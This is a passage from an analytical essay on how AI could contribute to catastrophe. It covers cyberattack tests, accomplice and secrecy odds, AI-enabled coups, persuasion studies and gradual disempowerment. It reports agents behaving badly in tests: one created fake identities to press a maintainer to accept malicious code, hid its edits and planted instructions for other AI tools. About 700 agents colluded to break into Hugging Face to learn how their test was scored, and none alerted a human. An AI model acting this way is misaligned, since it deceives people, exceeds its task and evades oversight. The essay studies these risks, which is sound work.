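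After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Reports differ on how much had been fixed by early November. CNA reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes, while The Vanguard USA repeats a claim that all the flaws had already been fixed. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update or monitor. Many hospitals and factories would struggle to do either. An attacker who can choose among thousands of organisations needs only one that is slow, so AI may make well-run networks safer while leaving others more exposed.

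Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Looser limits would help defenders but would also make attackers more likely to gain access to the best models.

Levi argued that a nuclear plotter must succeed at every stage while the defender need succeed only once, and this still applies inside a network. A security team that notices an intruder at any stage can cut off access. But an AI working overnight can complete an attack before anyone reads the alert. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Haigh thinks the newest models may already be able to break into some British organisations without human help. He expects such attacks to be detectable, which will help only if defenders react in time.

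### From a break-in to a catastrophe

In Zero Energy, the models had to gain control of one group of computers but did not have to damage anything. An attacker who wanted to kill many people would have to reach the systems that run physical equipment, know how to make that equipment fail dangerously, and defeat the safety devices and manual controls that operators fall back on. To kill millions, the attacker would probably have to do this in many places and prevent repairs for weeks. Success on Zero Energy is not evidence that an attacker could do any of these things. Cooling Tower is more relevant because it includes industrial systems, but it is a small network with no defenders.

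Past attacks also suggest that the gap is wide. The DeepMind team's thirteen cases, chosen for their exceptional impact, include a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and a 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. None caused anywhere near the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe. The gap is much narrower for the threshold in California's law, because the 2017 NotPetya attack, also among the thirteen, cost companies billions of dollars.

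This record comes from a time when every major attack needed skilled people, who could work on only a few targets at once. Cheap, autonomous attacks could hit hundreds of organisations in the same week, and those organisations would then compete for the same specialists to restore their systems. Real networks are already vulnerable to autonomous agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But AISI tested each of its networks separately, so its results do not show how well a country would recover from many break-ins at once.

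## How much does a catastrophe depend on others who cooperate?

Most of Mueller's barriers to nuclear terrorism concerned secrecy and the loyalty of accomplices. AI scenarios also often depend on other people's help. A group with a design for a pathogen still needs someone to sell it materials, and an agent inside a company's network may need an employee to approve a payment. RAND's team thought an AI could not cause extinction unless it could persuade or deceive people into helping.

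### Six kinds of accomplice

Accomplices differ in why they help and how much they know, which affects how likely they are to stop and what they could report.

| Accomplice | Why they help | What could make them refuse, notice or report |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | They share the aim | Second thoughts, a quarrel, a reward for informing |
| Paid and unaware | It looks like ordinary work | An odd order, a rule that they check their customers |
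| Deceived | They believe a false story about who is asking, or why | A call to the supposed sender, a sceptical colleague |
| Coerced | They fear a threat | An offer of protection, or a threat that stops being credible |
| Official | Their job is to authorise such requests | A legal duty to refuse, a second signature, fear of blame |
| Another AI system | Its training or instructions lead it to comply | Training to refuse, monitoring, human approval of its actions |

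A willing accomplice can help a plot the most, but he can also do the most damage because he knows what to tell the police. A courier who thinks he is delivering ordinary equipment has nothing to report unless something looks odd, so a plotter gains by splitting the work into jobs that each seem harmless. Deceived people are riskier to rely on, since a single phone call may expose the lie. Coerced people have the strongest reason to report the plot, and the plotter has to keep the threat against them credible for as long as the plot lasts.

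Most of the people whose cooperation a plotter needs are replaceable. If one supplier turns down an order, the plotter can try another. But an official may be the only person who can give a particular authorisation, and a refusal then blocks that route unless the plotter can bypass the office.

### What each recruit adds to the risk

Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it. If these chances are independent, a plot known to *n* people stays secret with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is about 36% for 20 people and 8% for 50. This is the main reason to think that the need for other people's cooperation strongly limits catastrophe.

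But the chances may not be independent. Members of a close-knit cult may all be loyal for the same reasons. Suppose 30% of groups are like this, and each of their members has only a 0.5% chance of exposing the plot. For the average to stay at 5%, each member of the other groups must have about a 6.9% chance.

| People who know | Secret kept, if independent | Secret kept, if 30% of groups are very loyal |
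|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 82% |
| 20 | 36% | 44% |
| 50 | 8% | 25% |

Shared loyalty makes little difference to a small plot but triples the chance that a plot of 50 people stays secret.

AI changes the calculation mainly by reducing the number of people a plot needs. If it lets 4 people do the work of 20, the chance of secrecy rises from 36% to 81%, even though each person is as likely to reveal the plot as before. If the group also needs 20 unaware suppliers, each with a 0.5% chance of noticing something and reporting it, the chance of secrecy falls only to 74%. Analysts should therefore count the people who must know the plot's purpose separately from those who contribute without knowing it.

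Exposure also doesn't always stop a plot. Somebody has to believe the report, and act on it in time.

### When soldiers and officials refused

Seizing a country takes far more people than a terrorist attack, and in past coups some of those people have refused to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and workers went on strike. He gave up within days. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

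Refusal to cooperate can stop a coup, but not reliably. Both examples are failed coups, whereas roughly half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. Soldiers often wait to see which side is winning before they choose one, so a plotter may need only a small loyal force and the appearance of control.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for others' cooperation by doing the work of people who might refuse. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson's interviewer Filan (2025) describes the danger as humans using AI to stage a coup, so the motive comes from a person rather than from the AI.

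In one of the three mechanisms the report describes, a head of government replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey him personally. Even a dictator now needs thousands of people to fight, collect taxes and run ministries, and any of them can disobey or leak information, which loyal AI systems would not do.

Someone with enough access inside an AI company could train a model to serve him while it appeared to behave normally, a scenario called *secret loyalties*. He would not need to control a government, because armies and ministries would install the model without knowing whom it served. If AI systems help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

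The remaining mechanism is *exclusive access*. A few people who controlled the most capable AI could use many copies of it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and influence the public. They would have the equivalent of a large expert staff without having to tell many experts what they were planning.

One difficulty is that AI cannot yet replace an army. Holding a capital city takes robots or autonomous weapons that work reliably among crowds, and people would first have to build, buy and install them. Those people could refuse too, which would move the obstacle to an earlier stage. But a government might automate its forces for ordinary reasons, such as cost or fear of a rival, and the people who approved each purchase would have no coup to refuse. (People may also hand over authority willingly, with nobody plotting at all.)

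Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with searching for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the best systems among several institutions. If the training worked, an AI soldier might be a stronger safeguard than a human one, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But anyone who controls the training could remove the refusal, so the safeguard depends on the people who oversee the developer.

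Exclusive access is also a demanding precondition. Rivals with AI of similar quality could detect a group's preparations and plan against them. A lead of a few months might be enough only if the group could use it to gain physical control within that time.

A LessWrong user commenting on the report argues that someone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power for itself. This might deter a cautious plotter, but everyone else would lose power either way.

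There is historical evidence that refusing to cooperate has protected some societies. The claim that AI could replace the people who refuse relies on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It also depends on how much of a state its leaders automate before anyone objects.

### Can AI out-persuade people?

A plotter who cannot replace people might use AI to win them over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders. Its four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

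In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

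The researchers gave the human experts time to prepare and offered the best performers in each expert group prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
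| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

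The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of similar length at a similar speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from supplying more information, although they cannot tell whether people weigh each claim, happen upon one that suits them or are just impressed by the quantity.

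The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

### Recruiting for serious harm

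These results are strong evidence that AI can persuade strangers in text conversations, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit people for a crime. The donors gave away part of a bonus they had just received, for a cause most people approve of, and risked nothing. An accomplice to mass murder would risk prison and have to overcome far stronger moral objections. The AI's advantage came from supplying facts, and a recruiter would have few facts to offer in favor of killing people.

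An accomplice must also stay persuaded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or any lasting effect on donations. A plot that takes months would need repeated conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it remains unknown whether these would sustain the effect.

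An AI could recruit people without being able to persuade the average person. It could approach thousands to find a few who are already sympathetic, but it would also reach people who might report it. Suppose it contacts 10,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 agrees to help and one in 100 alerts the police. It would gain 10 recruits and be reported 100 times. If better persuasion tripled the share who agreed, the AI could find 10 recruits by approaching about 3,300 people, but about 33 of them would still report it. To recruit in secret, it would have to identify sympathetic people before revealing what it wanted.

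Deception avoids much of this difficulty. A laboratory technician who would never knowingly help with mass murder might still carry out a request that she thinks is routine and comes from her manager. The experiments are more worrying here, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. But the technician could check with her manager, while the participants had little reason to check what they were told in a 15-minute conversation.

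### The maintainer who refused

An agent tried this kind of deception on real people in July 2026, during a test at the UK's AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which models had internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

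In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent files and messages directly to other people. One recipient suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

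Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the permitted limits. AISI found no resulting harm, but could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Much of the public account comes from AISI itself, which declined Scientific American's interview requests but planned an independent review with METR.

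The refusal is evidence that a human whose approval is necessary can stop an AI agent, even one that manufactures support for its request. But it is only one refusal, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent can also try many maintainers. If each had a 5% chance of accepting a malicious change, an agent that approached 50 independent projects would have a 92% chance of at least one approval. A failed attempt might make the other projects more cautious, though. In AISI's test, the agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, triggered an alert, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

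*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes specialists who warned after the incident against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the agent's code, an agent that tries 50 projects has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring a second reviewer's approval on every project would cut that to about 12%, assuming the two reviewers judge independently. If both rely on the same invented endorsements, the second adds much less protection.

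The agent also tried to recruit other AI systems. It planted instructions where it expected people's AI coding tools to find and follow them, and it posted public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same exercise. Later agents found these and reused its accounts.

### Seven hundred agents

AI agents had joined one another's projects on a much larger scale earlier that month. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, intending each to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they began looking for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of these then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn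 how the test was scored.

Recruitment was quick, and more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Some agents also recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing the test. They looked for agents with little time left, argued that the results would help hundreds of others, and reminded reluctant agents of their promises. At least one recruit hesitated and then appears to have gone ahead.

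Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real person for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, but carried on. The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, though between three and six considered it.

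A human conspiracy of 1,200 people would almost certainly leak. If each person had an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 170,000.

The agents were not following a leader's orders, though. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scoring, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help the group. The agents had similar tasks, so they had similar reasons to join. Agents working for different owners on unrelated tasks might be much harder to recruit.

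The agents' silence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test did not show what they would have done with a clearly marked channel to a human. Some of the agents that considered reporting the attack saw no easy way to do it, and none of them looked for one.

### Do copies count as separate accomplices?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst could treat 700 copies as 700 accomplices or as one, depending on what they are counting.

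The agents worked as separate individuals who divided up the attack, shared discoveries, and achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have done. They also had the problems of a large organisation. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One accidentally impersonated another, after which some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

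As possible informers, the copies were much closer to one than to hundreds. Two copies of a model have the same training, so if one would join an attack in a given situation, the other probably would too. Adding the seven-hundredth copy hardly changes the chance that any of them objects, so the 5% calculation for human recruits does not apply. The copies still varied a little, since one declined and another used its veto. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so using a second model from the same company did not provide much of a check.

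A coup leader who replaces 10,000 soldiers with 10,000 copies of an AI model needs the obedience of one system instead of 10,000 people. If that system reliably refuses, every copy refuses, and the leader can't look for a more willing one. Using copies therefore makes total obedience or total refusal more likely, and the outcome depends more on how developers train and test the model before anyone uses it.

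Copies can also fail together for physical reasons. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. A human network would rarely lose so many members at the same time, but agents that depend on one company's computers can all stop when that company cuts them off.

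The same reasoning applies to AI systems that watch other AI systems. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents, which included copies of itself. A company that has one model check another's work should therefore not estimate the chance that both fail by multiplying their failure rates, because the checker may share the other model's blind spots.

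## Which catastrophes does a list of obstacles describe badly?

A list of obstacles describes badly a catastrophe that nobody plots. A plotter has to find money, equipment and accomplices, and other people may try to stop the plot. But people might give AI systems money, access and authority because each step seems useful, and the usual obstacles would then hardly matter.

### Handing over control

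In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence over their societies little by little as AI takes over the work those societies depend on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without AI systems conspiring to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second is that economies and governments need people. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies mostly make things that workers want and can afford. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so he has some reason to keep them fed and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think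 this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

AI could remove the dependence. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one whose managers check everything. AI systems are also cheap to copy, and employers don't pay payroll taxes on them. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will need AI even more. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. These changes reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend money persuading the public and politicians to allow more of it.

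In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but no longer decide where society is going. In the more severe one, *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic needs, and this could end in extinction.

An AI agent that has escaped from its developer must rent computers under a false identity, but an AI that manages a company's purchasing already has access to the company's bank account, and the staff who depend on it will want it to keep running. The AI may also be doing what the company asked. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent human disempowerment.

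### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Drawing on a history of military technology, he argues that an invention makes a course of action possible but people decide whether to take it. He expects some people to organise against AI and some countries to adopt it much more slowly than others.

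This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people might not, because AI would also be weakening the governments and shared culture through which people coordinate. But that shows how resistance could fail and gives little indication of how likely this is. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring either, since he thinks the largest disruption may come from conflict over AI, before the technology is powerful enough to cause that much disruption itself.

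Another objection is that a slow process leaves time to respond. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and can use AI to help them deal with it unless that AI is severely misaligned. AI that reliably serves people could even increase their control. This objection is strong if people can still reverse the early steps when the harm becomes obvious, but they may not be able to if they depend on AI by then.

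Critics also point out that AI companies have human owners, so the likely result might be a small group of very powerful people. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it differs from the disempowerment of humanity. Defenders of the argument reply that ownership means little unless a government enforces it. British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example also supports Jedlička, since English kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, and one was executed.

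### Preconditions that depend on speed

An analyst studying gradual disempowerment would need a very different list from the one for an attack:

| Precondition | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| AI can replace people in nearly all work, including new kinds of jobs | The share of national income that goes to workers |
| Organisations that keep people in charge lose to those that do not | Whether companies that delegate more to AI grow faster |
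| People do not keep their influence by owning or taxing AI | Who owns AI companies, and how governments raise revenue |
| Governments, markets and culture fail to correct one another | Whether popular limits on AI survive lobbying |
| People cannot reverse the change | Whether organisations can still operate without AI |

Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages may therefore be poor evidence that people are keeping their economic influence.

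A more basic difficulty is that the outcome depends on how quickly people hand over control and take it back. Suppose people make all of a country's important decisions today, and each year they hand 5% of their remaining decisions to AI and take back a fixed percentage of the decisions AI makes. In a second version, their ability to take decisions back weakens as they lose influence, so a rate of 10% falls to 5% once they make only half the decisions.

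| Starting rate at which people take decisions back | Share they keep in the long run, if the rate stays constant | Share they keep if the rate weakens with their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 67% | 50% |
| 4% a year | 44% | Almost none |

The numbers are invented, but they show how Kulveit and colleagues could be right about the pressures while Jedlička is also right that resistance can limit them. In all four cases people hand over decisions and resist doing so, so a list of true-or-false conditions could not identify the one case that ends in disempowerment.

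The method therefore needs a model of how the conditions change over time, with researchers using the list to decide what to measure. A flowchart only partly solves this problem. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many AI systems, but the flowchart for it starts with capable AI and ends with people who cannot afford to live. An analyst who followed it would miss a scenario in which society is prosperous but people no longer have any influence.

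### Can a catastrophe happen by accident?

A list of obstacles also describes accidents badly, because nobody plots them. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that none of the extinction scenarios his RAND team studied "could happen by accident". Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without any hostility or intention to harm, a position closer to Vermeer's than it sounds.

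Part of the confusion comes from the word "accident". It usually means an event that nobody was trying to cause, but researchers also use it for harm that no *person* intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* classifies a takeover by a power-seeking AI as an "accident risk", even though the AI would be acting deliberately. Vermeer means that an AI would have to pursue extinction deliberately, but he accepts that developers might create such an AI unintentionally, which would count as an accident under the second definition.

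Much of the remaining disagreement comes from considering different outcomes. RAND considered only extinction, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent disempowerment, which could result from ordinary delegation without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki agree with RAND that serious harm is not enough to establish extinction, and that an analyst must explain why no scattered group would survive. They do not give a complete account of how extinction could happen unintentionally. Some disagreement would remain even if both considered only extinction, because an AI could knowingly accept extinction as a side effect.

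Sienicki and Sienicki describe several ways an AI with no hostile aim could do serious harm, such as pursuing a flawed target too effectively. Suppose an AI chooses the power grid plan with the highest score out of 100, and no plan's score differs from its true value by more than 3 points. The chosen plan can then be at most 6 points worse than the best one, because the score might overrate the chosen plan by 3 and underrate the best by 3. That guarantee is useful only if the 3-point limit holds for every plan the AI could choose. Engineers may have checked the limit only for familiar plans, and a more capable AI may find an unfamiliar one that the score overrates by 50.

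Several systems can also fail together. Suppose a country's power grid and telephone network each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same year is one in 10,000. If both systems rely on the same AI model, and a fault in it would disable them, the chance could be as high as one in 100. The expected number of failures is 0.02 a year either way, so an analyst looking only at averages would see no difference. But the grid would be much harder to repair if the engineers could not telephone one another.

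Organisations can make such failures more likely even when everyone in them behaves reasonably. A developer may assume that the operator has tested an AI system in its new setting, while the operator assumes that the developer or a regulator has. Competition makes these failures more likely still if each company fears that it will fall behind by being careful.

Most of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to learn how their test was scored. The attack is therefore good evidence that agents can do unintended damage without hostility, but weak evidence that such damage could become a catastrophe, because the agents broke into one company and caused nothing close to mass deaths.

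A list of obstacles can describe many accidents if analysts ask, as safety engineers do, how each protection could fail rather than what an attacker would need to obtain. Such a list would leave out most of Mueller's barriers to nuclear terrorism, because an accident does not require secrecy or loyal accomplices. A fault tree is less useful for failures that spread in unexpected ways. For those, analysts also need simulations and exercises in which several systems fail at once, and records of near misses.

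### Methods nobody has thought of

Analysts can list only the methods they know or can imagine. A calculation can include a branch for other methods, but the probability of that branch is hard to estimate if the attacker is far more intelligent than the analyst.

In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that people could not foresee what such an AI would do. He compares its plans to an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with the complete design, they would not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they did not know. He accepts that a superintelligent AI might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, which people understand completely, but he expects it to win in complicated areas that people understand poorly, such as the human mind.

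Yudkowsky offers one concrete scenario, in which an AI gets people to help it build microscopic machines. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligent AI could do. Proving that the machines would not work would not refute his argument, because he would expect the AI to use something better.

He also cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is good evidence that human skill is not an upper limit, but weaker evidence about unknown physical technologies, because a program can play millions of games of Go without waiting for physical experiments. Luuk's argument about slow experiments still applies in a laboratory. Yudkowsky replies that a much more intelligent system would need less evidence than people do, but nobody knows how much less.

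One objection is that this claim is almost impossible to test. If a critic shows that ten methods would fail, a supporter can say the AI would use an eleventh. Yudkowsky criticises people who respond to warnings by saying "we'll have to wait on experimental evidence". He thinks the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine this difficulty without taking a side on the risk itself. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The argument they study has three premises that must all hold:

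- people cannot specify what they value perfectly;
- an AI with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, for example by taking things apart for resources;
- enough disruption would kill everyone.

The AI must also get around any restrictions on it, and any one of four ways is enough. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate them with a powerful robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot the order does not cover, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something nobody foresaw, such as exploiting an unknown weakness in the human mind to make its overseer cancel the order.

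A model that tests this argument would have to include everything the argument depends on. Researchers could not simply label one action "help" and another "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of what they want to test. The AI would have to be able to change almost anything, and humanity would have to be able to die out. To test the route through unforeseen actions, the model would also need possibilities that its designer did not know about. The simple games that researchers can fully analyse leave out most of these features, and nobody can calculate the best strategy in the real world, which has all of them.

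Experiments would not easily fill the gap, because they might require increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the hypothesis were true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk may be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real. They add that the hypothesis concerns unlimited pursuit of a goal, which may never be achievable. They also say that researchers might be able to study parts of the problem separately.

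A list of obstacles doesn't capture how often AI finds routes that experts have missed. For example, two models got through AISI's Zero Energy network after specialists had reviewed its design without finding a complete route. A mistake in the setup helped the models, and an AI can test ideas quickly in software, so we can learn little from the result about unknown physics. But it shows that a failed search by experts can be poor evidence that no route exists.

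A failed search for a workable route to catastrophe is more reassuring the more likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a route exists. If the search had an 80% chance of finding an existing route, finding nothing lowers the analyst's estimate to 17%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls only to 47%. A search by experts may be close to the first case when the attacker is a person with ordinary skills. Yudkowsky's argument implies that it is closer to the second, or worse, when the attacker is a superintelligent AI.

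Analysts can therefore fix a list of obstacles for attackers whose abilities they can measure, by testing how many routes their searches miss. For an AI far beyond human ability, they need arguments that hold whatever method it uses, such as that nobody will build it or that it will have no harmful goal. Limiting its access is a less certain answer, because Yudkowsky thinks even a modest channel to the outside world would be enough. A few obstacles, such as the need to reach isolated communities, would still apply to any direct method of causing extinction.

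### Lists that outsiders cannot check

An attacker may learn from a good list of obstacles which step to spend most of his money on, or find an alternative he had overlooked. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call their analysis "deliberately non-operational", meaning it covers the conditions for a catastrophe and possible defences but not procedures for causing harm.

This restraint makes such work harder to check. Vermeer's Scientific American article, for example, does not explain how his team reached its judgement about combined pathogens, so readers have to trust the team. An explanation detailed enough for a biologist to verify might be dangerous. By contrast, Mueller published all twenty of his barriers to nuclear terrorism, so Allison could challenge them individually.

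Vague lists can make an attack look easier or harder than it is. In the museum theft, a public list might say only that the gang needs "access to the display case". A reader who did not know about the guard's key could not tell that the analyst had forgotten it, or had overlooked an alarm that would make the theft harder. Gradual disempowerment largely avoids this problem, because its preconditions can be listed in detail without giving anyone a procedure to follow.

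For attacks, independent experts could review the full list in confidence and publish their conclusions, including any disagreements. Outsiders would still need evidence that the review was thorough. The organisers could plant errors in the list, as Murray and colleagues did when they tested an expert reviewer, and publish how many the reviewers caught. That would measure how carefully the reviewers read, but not whether they would notice a route that everyone had missed.

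Analysts can sometimes publish the details later, just as software companies can fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. There may be no comparable fix for a weakness in the human immune system, so some biological details might have to stay secret indefinitely. Secrecy also means fewer people can spot mistakes. Ouagrham-Gormley found that weapons programmes learned less when they kept their scientists apart, and the same could happen to people trying to stop such programmes.
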